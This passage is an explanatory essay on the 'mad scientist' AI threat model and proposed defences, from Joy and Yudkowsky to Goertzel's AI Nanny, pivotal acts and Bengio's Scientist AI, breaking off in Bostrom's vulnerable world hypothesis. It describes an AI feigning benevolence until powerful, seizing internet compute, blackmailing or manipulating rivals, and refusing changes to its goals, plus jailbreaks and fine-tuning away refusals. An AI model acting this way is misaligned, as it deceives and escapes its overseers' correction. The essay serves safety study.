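# The "mad scientist" threat model: dangerous AI built by small or rogue actors, and the case for pre-emptive defence

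## What the threat model claims and where it came from

The "mad scientist" threat model is the claim that a single small actor, reckless or malicious and working outside regulation, could cause a global catastrophe by building or releasing a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack and with what means. "Mad scientist" is an informal label. A small actor here means an individual, a group or a minor company with far fewer chips, staff and funds than a leading AI developer.

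Most proposals for making AI safe apply to a handful of large companies and the governments that oversee them. If the threat model is right, the danger would remain even if all of them behaved perfectly. People who accept the model disagree about the remedy. Some want to build a safe and powerful AI first, as a defence. Others would keep the chips and the models out of the wrong hands, or strengthen ordinary defences such as disease surveillance and computer security. Many people doubt that the lone builder is realistic.

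### How developers make an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these weights. For a language model, the training program takes a stretch of text, has the network predict the next word fragment (a token), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on tasks and graded answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some of them. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

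Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes only about two operations per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training takes some 30 billion times as much. Someone who gets hold of the finished weights can therefore run the model without doing the training, which takes nearly all of the compute.

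Alignment is the match between what people intend an AI system to do and what it does. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives the example of an AI instructed to fix climate change. Without any malice, it might design a virus that kills a large part of humanity, because the instructions left "harm" vague and human activity is the main obstacle. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warn that a powerful AI may have other uses for the energy and materials people need to survive. They use "Friendly AI" to mean an AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable as it improves itself.

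That last condition refers to an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. He argued that once a machine can raise its own intelligence, each improvement helps it find the next, and it soon far surpasses humans. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and later writers called it the technological singularity. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, each advance speeds up the process by making the AI better at research, but the easiest improvements come first and the rest are harder to find, which slows it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side in the debate express its assumed returns on investment as a curve that historical evidence could contradict.

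An intelligence explosion would make small builders far more dangerous, since they would need only a system good enough to begin improving itself. But the threat model does not depend on one. An AI that helped its owner make and spread a pandemic pathogen could be catastrophic without improving itself.

### The argument, premise by premise

Writers seldom set the argument out in full. Made explicit, it has five premises and a conclusion.

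1. Somebody could build an AI system capable of causing a global catastrophe. People who doubt that AI will ever be that powerful reject the argument here, but most of those who argue about small actors accept this much.
2. The cost of obtaining such a system falls over time, until small actors can afford it. Disputes about chip prices, more efficient training methods and the spread of freely downloadable models are disputes about this premise.
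3. At least one of the small actors who can obtain the system is reckless or malicious enough to build or release it. Critics who find the lone builder unrealistic attack this premise by asking how many people would want to do it, and how many of those could run a difficult technical project.
4. One such system is enough for a catastrophe. Anyone who expects defenders with better AI to contain a single hostile system denies this.
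5. Laws, treaties and monitoring will not stop every such actor. Advocates of tight control over chips and data centres answer that a good enough regime could.
6. So something must be in place before the first such actor succeeds. The quarrel here is over what to put in place, and over whether acting first, above all by racing to build a very powerful AI, is more dangerous than the threat.

The argument is weakest where it needs premises 2, 3 and 5 to be true of the same actor at the same time. Murderous people, capable small laboratories and countries without AI laws all exist, but it does not follow that any one group is murderous, capable and out of reach of the law. Such a group may not appear for a long time, though several could appear quickly if the price of building dangerous AI falls so far that anyone can do it.

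How capable an AI must be to count as dangerous depends on what AI everybody else has, which complicates premise 4. Defenders can buy cheaper AI too, so the price of a given capability may drop a long way without a proportionate rise in danger.

Bengio gives the most careful defence of premise 1, in a series of numbered hypotheses and claims. He argues that brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence. A computer with human-level learning ability would go on to surpass people, because it could copy itself onto many other computers and pool what all the copies learned. Developers already know how to train systems that pursue goals. He concludes that people could build a superintelligent, goal-directed AI once they know the principles, and that such a system could do catastrophic harm unless its goals strictly included human well-being. Bengio accepts the obvious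 objection that these things could happen but won't necessarily. In his account, they would happen because someone builds such a system, either on purpose or without understanding the consequences.

The same essay compares the power used by brains and AI training clusters, which bears on the cost premise. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while the clusters of 10,000 chips that trained the leading language models of the time drew roughly a million. Bengio uses the comparison to argue that evolution had to search under a tight energy limit and engineers do not. It also suggests that human-level intelligence does not physically require a data centre. But it is unclear how much of the gap engineers can close, since a brain has the results of a very long evolutionary search built in.

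### Malicious, careless and sincere builders

The label "mad scientist" covers people with very different motives. A malicious builder wants the catastrophe, or wants something that seems worth causing it. Bengio lists the familiar sources of such violence: anger at injustice; hatred that grows out of racism, conspiracy theories or cults; sociopathy; and psychotic episodes. The damage has been limited so far because such people are fairly rare and individuals generally lack the means to harm humanity as a whole. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them those means. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge capital and expertise and destroy one city or region per bomb.

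A careless builder wants a product or an advantage over rivals and skips the precautions. Bengio's examples are large organisations, such as armed forces preparing for cyberwar and companies in fierce competition, which may find that systems with more autonomy perform better. The temptation is at least as strong for a small company with no safety staff and little reputation to lose. A builder who tests only how a system behaves could also wrongly judge it safe. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it had enough power to stop pretending.

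Another kind of builder has thought about the danger and is convinced that the project is good. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) thought that by far the greatest danger of AI was people concluding too early that they understood it. Few people would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, but someone might well press it if they were confident that it did something else. He pictured researchers who accumulate working algorithms without a deep understanding of the combined system, and who expect the result to be friendly for no reason they could spell out. He thought that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is survivable, as long as the builders know that they don't know.

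Careless, malicious and sincere builders call for different remedies. The threat of a lawsuit can make a careless company take more care, but it will mean little to someone bent on mass murder. A malicious group has to hide, whereas sincere ones can publish, recruit and raise money openly. Sincere builders may even be motivated by fear of somebody else's mad scientist. This complicates the case for having a small, dedicated team build a friendly AI before others build a hostile one, because an outsider who doubts the team's theory will see it as the sincere builder in Yudkowsky's warning.

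### Four routes to a dangerous system

A small actor could train a model from scratch. This takes far more compute than the other routes, and therefore more chips, electricity and money, all of which leave traces. Compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a law or agreement applies, can help catch builders who take this route but do little about those who take the others.

Modifying an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is much cheaper than training a new one because somebody else has already paid for the initial training. Further training on a modest set of examples can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests or make it more capable in a specialist field.

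Someone who stole weights would have a model that its developer chose not to publish, possibly one stronger than any public model. They would still need hardware to run it, and the largest models need a lot.

The remaining route is to run existing models, unchanged, as agents. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task without a person approving each step. Bengio cited Auto-GPT, an early program of this type, as evidence that people could turn a language model with little agency of its own into a goal-driven system. He expected that any hacker would soon be able to give an open model standing instructions, including genocidal ones, though no model at the time was intelligent enough to carry those out. An attacker can also pay for access to a developer's own model and look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions.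 Users found jailbreaks for ChatGPT within months of its release. However, the developer can monitor the attacker's account and close it.

A group that downloads, steals or rents a model starts with something a larger developer already has. Its system may be less restrained than the developer's but is unlikely to be much more capable, and defenders can expect to have AI of about the same strength. A small group that trains its own model by a method nobody else has found is more dangerous, because it could surprise the world with a system ahead of everyone else's. Early writers on the threat had this second case in mind. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected in 2010 that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight, and that faster hardware alone would not solve it. A small group could much more plausibly find such an insight than build a data centre.

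### From Bill Joy to "Moore's Law of Mad Science"

The first lone destroyer in this literature was a biologist. In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. It grew out of a short talk of 2 October 1999, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). *Why the future doesn't need us* recalls Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist is driven insane by the murder of his family and releases a plague in revenge. Joy had also been reading Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had not trained as a molecular biologist.

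Joy argued that the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century needed rare materials, secret information or large-scale programmes, so in practice only states could build them. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) would need none of these. Knowledge alone would be enough, which put accidents and abuses "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". The products could also copy themselves, so one robot or organism could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

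Joy rejected defensive shields. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere itself, and he judged that shields against the other technologies would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedents were the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that verification would be harder this time. Nuclear work divides fairly well into civilian and military, and inspectors can measure radioactivity, but the new technologies were thoroughly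 commercial, and verification would require companies to give up some secrecy and citizens some privacy.

Joy's record as a forecaster is mixed. He thought a breakthrough in molecular assemblers, machines that build objects atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not come. He expected enough computing power for an intelligent robot by 2030, which no longer looks rash. But he wrongly expected that the technology would not require large facilities. Developers advanced AI with enormous data centres full of scarce chips, and small actors have mostly had to wait for what those developers release. Joy's main worry about machines was that a superior robot species would displace humanity, and he discussed the lone individual with a grudge chiefly in the passages on biology.

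Eliezer Yudkowsky applied that figure to AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI. His employer, the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it in June 2001. Joy had repeatedly written that "we" must give these technologies up, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep getting faster. AI would come within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of "a lone hacker in a basement", and might eventually arise by accident. He suggested that anyone who hoped to halt computing worldwide should first get every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, as a test case.

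The mechanism behind this sequence is the closest thing the threat model has to a theory. Other futurists drew a rising curve of computing power that would one day cross the level of the human brain. Yudkowsky instead plotted the intelligence a researcher needs to create AI, as a line that falls as more computing power makes the problem easier. Below the line are peaks of various heights, which represent the best AI projects of the day, and AI arrives when the line touches the tallest. More computing power does not reduce the intelligence needed to work out how to make an AI friendly, because that is a problem of understanding.

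So the order of events matters a great deal. At first only the most gifted researchers can build an AI, and Yudkowsky hoped that people of that ability could also make it friendly. If the skill required keeps falling, any good hacker can build one, including many who could never make it safe. With a large surplus of computing power, crude methods such as artificial evolution would work at least as well as careful design, and a project that ignored safety would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, "but not a hundred". He also thought a ban would make things worse, because the most advanced project would then be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state.

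Yudkowsky condensed this into a well-known joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The joke plays on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The wording goes back to one of his recorded talks, and the reasoning was in print by June 2001, in the falling line of *Creating Friendly AI*.

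Nobody has measured such a rate, and it is not clear how anyone would. A forum post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, takes the idea seriously but finds it vague. It asks whether the size of the drop and the interval are constant across history, which hardly seems possible, and what they depend on if they are not. If they depend mostly on economic growth, then lifting people out of poverty also brings the danger closer. The post distinguishes the "law" from Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which is about what would happen if some technology made mass destruction easy. The joke makes the stronger claim that mass destruction is already getting easier.

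IQ is also a doubtful unit, because even a brilliant person needs chips to train a large model, and someone mediocre can run a stolen copy. Skill still matters, but a group can hire specialists or use their tools. People who debate the second premise today use dollars and FLOP instead.

Yudkowsky later moved away from his 2001 position. In 2010 he and his colleagues at the Institute still held that AI's benefits, and the competitive advantage it would bring, would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. Some years later, according to *a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky*, he called for an international coalition to ban large training runs. The coalition would track every sale of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training, and monitor all data centres. Its members would have to be willing to risk armed conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre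 in a country that had not signed. He called this his "best bad take" and said he had no realistic plan.

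## The case for building a friendly AI first

Before he called for a ban, Yudkowsky's answer to the mad scientist was to build a friendly AI first. His fullest argument for this is in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He argued that other people will keep building AIs whatever any one group decides, that one of those AIs may be able to wipe out humanity, and that perhaps only another AI could stop it. He concluded that the first AI powerful enough to matter has to be friendly.

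### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if a single person or small group defects. A majority strategy needs most members of some large existing group, such as a parliament or the United Nations, and can work despite a few holdouts. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent, will and money to finish a particular task.

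He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, and giving up a technology altogether, as Joy had urged, usually requires one. Majority strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades of building a movement and a good deal of luck. They look easier than they are because history books leave out the movements that failed. Local strategies are usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing global politics.

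This classification has a gap, because a ban does not strictly need everyone's consent. A majority willing to use force can make the holdouts comply. Yudkowsky's later proposal for a coalition that would destroy unmonitored data centres is a plan of this kind. The coalition would have to find the holdouts, which gets harder as the equipment they need gets smaller.

### What the plan depends on

Which strategy could work depends on what a single AI is able to do. The chapter describes four cases.

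| What is true of AI | What people would have to do |
|---|---|
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones | Make most AIs friendly |
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of hostile ones | Build one friendly AI at some point |
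| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is hostile, and can prevent or defeat hostile AIs if it is friendly | Make the first one friendly |
| One AI can destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly AIs, and no AI can stop researchers from building more | Make sure that nobody ever builds a hostile AI |

Which row is true depends on what kinds of mind are possible, so nobody can choose it or change it by law. Yudkowsky compared the question to the value of the speed of light.

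If AIs can protect people as the first row assumes, the police can deal with the mad scientist. Yudkowsky likened this case to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do only limited damage. A law might require researchers to report how they keep their AIs friendly, and penalise those whose AIs cause harm. Some researchers would still break the law or make mistakes, but society would cope. However, a majority strategy, which relies on most people cooperating, fails if a single hostile AI can cause a global catastrophe. If a thousand groups can build one and 99 per cent of them obey the law, ten groups still do not.

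The second row is the most comfortable. It would hold if, for example, institutions could reliably tell friendly AIs from hostile ones and give the friendly ones revocable power. The first two rows both treat an AI as something like an unusually able person, which Yudkowsky thought was probably wrong.

### The first-mover effect

In the third row, the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence decides the outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky called this the first-mover effect and gave *Homo sapiens* as a past example. Chimpanzees are very close evolutionary relatives of humans, yet humans ended up with all the technology because they passed the threshold slightly earlier.

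Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a sudden jump. The gap between a dull person and Einstein looks huge to people but is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI could cross it quickly. An AI that became competent enough might also take over much more hardware, for instance by spreading across the internet. And self-improvement may have a critical point, as a nuclear chain reaction does. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, before the process dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. Yudkowsky chose these values as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. It would also change as the AI used up the easy improvements, so it might not stay above 1.

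The chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic describes three ways the effect could occur. In the first, an AI passes the critical point and becomes superintelligent within weeks, and there are so few other projects that none produces an AI that reaches this point before the first can overcome all opposition. In the second, two AIs are very close, but one builds molecular assemblers six hours before the other and uses them to disable its rival's research. In the third, the first AI to absorb the internet's computing power keeps it from the others, then slows their projects through economic pressure, blackmail or manipulation.

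A first-mover effect helps a small team in one respect, because the team has to get friendly AI right only "in one place and one time, not every time everywhere". But it has to succeed on the first try, before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate how likely sharp jumps were, though he thought them more likely than not. He argued for planning around them regardless, because an AI designed to stay friendly through very fast growth should also stay friendly through slow growth, just as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars. If no jump came, researchers could switch to making most AIs friendly, with the hard technical work already done.

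The bridge argument is fairly convincing about engineering but less so about strategy. A team that believes the first AI will decide everything has reasons to hurry and keep secrets, and it would regret both if AI grew slowly.

### The ace of clubs

Yudkowsky considered the case in the fourth row unlikely, and thought this was lucky because humanity would be doomed in that case. No friendly AI could stop new AIs from being built, so a hostile superintelligence would eventually appear, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs. If each new superintelligence had an independent 2 per cent chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile AI would pass one half at the thirty-fifth. More careful researchers could lower the 2 per cent and delay the first hostile AI, but they could not prevent it for ever.

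The same argument counts against a compromise in which developers build only AIs that choose not to increase their abilities beyond a fixed point. Such capped AIs might be perfectly safe. But if they can neither defeat an uncapped AI nor prevent anyone from building one, they "cancel out of the equation", and development continues until somebody builds a superintelligence, friendly or hostile. By this reasoning, a company that makes a harmless assistant does not reduce the threat from a mad scientist unless the assistant can help to stop one.

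This claim is too strong as stated. Capped AIs could find software flaws before attackers do, design vaccines, or help researchers work out how to make stronger AIs safe, so a hostile AI would face a better-protected world. Capped AIs would make no difference only if a superintelligence could beat any number of them, however much they had prepared. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has since examined in detail whether good AIs could hold off a bad one.

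### Why the Institute preferred friendly AI to a treaty

In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues added the more political argument that a treaty against something so useful would be hard to enforce, because every government that signed it would always have a reason to cheat. They concluded that it was better to work on the AI's motives than to try to stop everybody from building one.

They also explained why they thought an AI could have reliable motives. Nobody could have predicted by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but an inspection could show that it searched for winning positions. Similarly, engineers might be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do without guaranteeing that it will succeed. To explain why the AI would tend to keep its goals, they imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He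 would refuse it because he does not want people to die. An AI that can foresee the effects of rewriting itself should likewise turn down most changes to its goals.

On this view, it is difficult to choose the right goals at the start because human values are complicated and change over time. An AI that held to the moral code of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The Institute suggested that the AI should do what people would tell it to do if they knew everything it knew.

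The same paper warned that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win an AI arms race. That is a problem for the Institute's own plan, which depends on a careful team finishing before careless ones.

### From one safe AI to a safe world

A friendly AI kept in a laboratory does not protect anyone from a dangerous AI built elsewhere. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls a solution local if it makes one particular AI safe, and global if it ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Most proposals are local and become global only with some further mechanism, such as an international agreement requiring everyone to use them, or a first AI powerful enough to prevent all others.

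Another option is to spread the alignment method itself. If anyone could buy alignment as a product, careless and sincere builders would have good reason to use it, since an AI that ignores its maker's wishes endangers the maker too. But this would not stop a malicious builder. Turchin and colleagues note that the buyer could still align an AI with a dangerous, selfish goal. A good alignment technique would even help someone bent on mass murder, because it would make the AI follow their instructions.

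A friendly AI built first can stop a malicious builder only if it has some power over other people's projects. The proposals differ mainly in how much power the AI would have, who would direct it and how long it would keep that power.

### An AI with lasting authority

The friendly AI described in 2008 has the largest job, which is to prevent hostile AIs from coming into existence or harming humanity, everywhere and indefinitely. Its designers choose its goals, and after that nobody directs it. Daniel Dewey, a researcher whose work Turchin and colleagues draw on, calls an AI that acts independently on a global scale a sovereign AI. He also distinguishes a proactive AI, which stops others from being built, from a reactive one, which only limits what they can do once they start to improve rapidly.

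A friendly AI need not conquer anyone to gain power. Turchin and colleagues mention two other routes, commercial success and an ability to find deals so attractive that every side accepts them. They consider the military route intrinsically risky, since a country might attack first if it expected its own projects to be shut down by a rival's AI.

Nobody directs this AI once it is running, so its makers must get a great deal right before they switch it on. This includes answering philosophical questions, such as what people would want if they knew more. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a forum post from 2013, looks at past attempts to solve philosophical problems and concludes that a team is very unlikely to solve so many of them completely and correctly. An AI that learns values as it runs would need fewer answers at the start, but its makers would still have to specify correctly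 how it should learn.

In the 2000s the Singularity Institute planned to build the first friendly AI itself, but in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that someone else could build it. He had little hope, though, of giving a random project that was about to destroy the world a set of results that would make its AI safe. The builders would need to have worked from the start with far more concern for safety than existing projects showed.

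### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's friendly AI was well beyond current or near-future science. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he proposed a more modest AI guardian that would keep things stable while people worked out how to build something better. His reason was a version of the mad scientist threat. He asked readers to imagine what a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training could do in a couple of decades if they teamed up with terrorists. He argued that individuals and groups would be able to cause more and more damage with less money and intelligence, and that human institutions were too slow to monitor them.

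The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance systems and control a very large number of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its mission and helping to end disease and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary.

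He saw two ways the Nanny could be installed. The most powerful governments could cooperate much more closely than they do now, or some party could build it and switch it on without asking everyone else. The second option fits poorly with the Nanny's own rule against acting over the objections of a large majority. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny with no end date, which would hold back superintelligence forever.

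A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ben Goertzel: Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* pointed out that the better AI meant to take over from the Nanny would itself be a threatening technology, and that somebody would have to research and test it while the Nanny was suppressing such research. The Nanny could presumably exempt approved projects, but it would then have to judge which of them were safe, and people wanted the extra 200 years mostly to make that judgement.

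Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both then at the Singularity Institute, raised a more serious objection. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, they argued that programmers would have to solve most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI to build a safe Nanny. An AI with robots everywhere and a mandate to stop dangerous research can do terrible things if it misreads its instructions. Goertzel replied that keeping goals stable is far harder in a mind that keeps redesigning itself than in one that doesn't. He is probably right, but goal stability is only one of the problems. He conceded that nobody could specify the Nanny's goals precisely, and that it might misinterpret even the instruction to listen to people who said it was misinterpreting them.

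Turchin and colleagues also describe weaker Nannies, the weakest of which is little more than a distributed surveillance system that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. This version depends much less on solving alignment, but it needs the backing of something close to a world government.

### One decisive act

By 2022, in his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was describing a much narrower job. He argued that people could not just decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, because graphics processors are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading actor became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker actors. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay the deadline.

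The leader would therefore have to use its AI for a pivotal act, a single action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The term once covered any event with enormous long-term effects, good or bad. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment theory reference site Arbital, reports that by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a later forum post, complains that people pick up the phrase from context and use it too broadly. Publishing a useful safety technique, for example, is not a pivotal act.

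Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that designs tiny machines to melt every large cluster of graphics processors in the world. He called the example unrealistic and used it mainly to show how powerful the AI would have to be. Destroying the chips once would only cause an expensive delay, so the machines would also have to stop anyone from building new clusters.

The developers direct this AI, and in principle they can switch it off when the job is done. It has to carry out one enormous task without killing anyone, which Yudkowsky thought was far beyond what anyone knew how to do, even though the developers wouldn't need to teach it everything people value. Even after the AI is off, something has to keep preventing new clusters for as long as the danger lasts, and whoever controls that machinery has lasting authority. Critics add that a laboratory planning such an act is itself a danger. The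 Institute, now called MIRI, has since turned to arguing for a ban. MIRI's *The Problem* forecasts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

### Bengio's public laboratories and Scientist AI

Bengio wants defensive AI too, but he worries as much about who would own it. In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he proposed that several secure laboratories under multilateral oversight should work on safe AI and on countermeasures against rogue systems. Their AI would have to detect and resist attacks by hostile AIs, but it would not need to stop everyone else's research by force. With several laboratories, no single one could easily seize power, and if one lost control of its AI, the others could respond. Because the arrangement has no natural end date, it is closer to a standing public defence service than to a single decisive act.

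The reasoning behind it appears in Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which separates two problems. The first is making a very capable AI behave as its developers intend. The second is coordinating so that no person, company or government abuses the AI and nobody anywhere has a catastrophic accident with one. He considers both unsolved. With perfect coordination, people would not strictly need to know how to control such an AI, because they could all refrain from risky experiments. But solving only the control problem would leave the AI's owner with enormous power. This is a gap in the other proposals, which focus on making the AI obey or act well and include rather little about who should be trusted to launch it.

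In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use them to answer questions, with explicit estimates of how uncertain the answers are. People could use it to speed up research or as a guardrail on other AIs. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the probability was too high. People would direct the system by asking it questions, and it would never take charge, so no handover would be necessary.

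Scientist AI may be easier to make safe than the other defenders because it does so little. But it works as a guardrail only where somebody installs it, and a malicious builder would leave it out, so it is a local solution in Turchin and colleagues' terms. It could still defend against the mad scientist indirectly, by helping the public laboratories develop countermeasures.

### The two things that must go right

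All of these defenders except Scientist AI need a project that is ahead of the others and has an AI it can trust. Time spent making the AI safe uses up the lead. Suppose the leading project is *L* months ahead of the next one that could do catastrophic harm. If it needs *S* months to make its AI safe, and the AI then needs *T* months to put its defence in place, the plan works only if *L* is greater than *S* + *T*.

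*L* may not be large. Turchin and colleagues point out that two inventors filed telephone patents within three hours of each other in 1876, and that the American and Soviet race to bring back material from the Moon in 1969 was decided by a matter of days. They estimated in 2019 that about 100 teams were working on AI, with about ten large companies doing most of the research. With so many teams, several might reach the threshold at about the same time.

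Defenders of the plan reply that the lead need not be long if the AI works quickly. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, six hours is enough. The blog post *Book review* (2008) called his claims about the speed of an AI takeover implausible, but said the argument needed only an important first-mover advantage, which depends weakly on speed. This is half right, because an AI could improve slowly and still win if its rivals were far behind, but close rivals could catch up before it did anything decisive. *L* and *T* therefore have to be judged together.

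Another reply is that a concentrated effort could create the lead. Turchin and colleagues discuss an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which would gather the best researchers in one place and might be more careful than later projects. The scientists who built the first atomic bomb calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. Later, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops, and Indian workers assembling their country's first device dropped explosives meant for it. But a few anecdotes from one technology are weak evidence that the first project is usually the safest.

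Keeping a lead over a lone builder is less of a problem than this debate suggests. A leading developer may be only months ahead of its nearest large competitor but years ahead of a group with a few hundred chips. If the large developers were all careful, or could agree to wait for each other, they could spend those years on safety. They hurry mostly because they fear one another. This changes if a small group finds a method nobody else has, because the large developers might not know they were behind.

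The alignment requirement is harder to get around. In 2010 the Institute's hopes depended on engineers being able to inspect an AI's goals. Yudkowsky had already warned in 2008 that neural networks were opaque. He described his nightmare as a world full of mature, powerful AI techniques that nobody could use to build a friendly AI without redoing decades of work. Developers went on to build today's leading systems from neural networks. Bengio notes that engineers design how such a system learns, not what it ends up doing, which makes hidden intentions hard to rule out. He adds that when the risks are this uncertain, developers can easily persuade themselves that they will find a good enough solution.

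One answer is to give the AI a more limited task, as in the Nanny and pivotal act proposals. This helps only up to a point, because any AI strong enough to stop every other project could also do great harm if its makers make a mistake. The other answer is that waiting is also dangerous, because if someone else is going to build a superintelligence anyway, a careful team may be the best hope even if it is unlikely to succeed.

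That last argument depends on comparing two probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives if the careful team goes ahead, and *q* the chance if it holds back. On survival alone, going ahead makes sense only if *p* is greater than *q*. Yudkowsky's card deck makes *q* look very small, because the cards keep being dealt until someone builds a friendly AI. But *q* would be much higher if governments could keep the necessary chips and models away from reckless builders, or if there were few such builders. A team that overestimates the threat will then take an unnecessary gamble.

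## The case for keeping the means out of reach

Governments already try to keep plutonium, nerve agents and the most dangerous pathogens away from almost everyone. Many people think they should do the same with the means of building dangerous AI. The most general argument for this applies to all technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks luck is the reason nobody has drawn one yet, and people cannot uninvent a technology once they have it.

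### "Easy nukes"

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. Police could have confiscated batteries and window panes, but bits of glass would have remained everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live with informers, police raids and summary executions for possessing banned materials.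 In the pessimistic version, order collapses and the explosions stop only when nobody can build another bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

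1. Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
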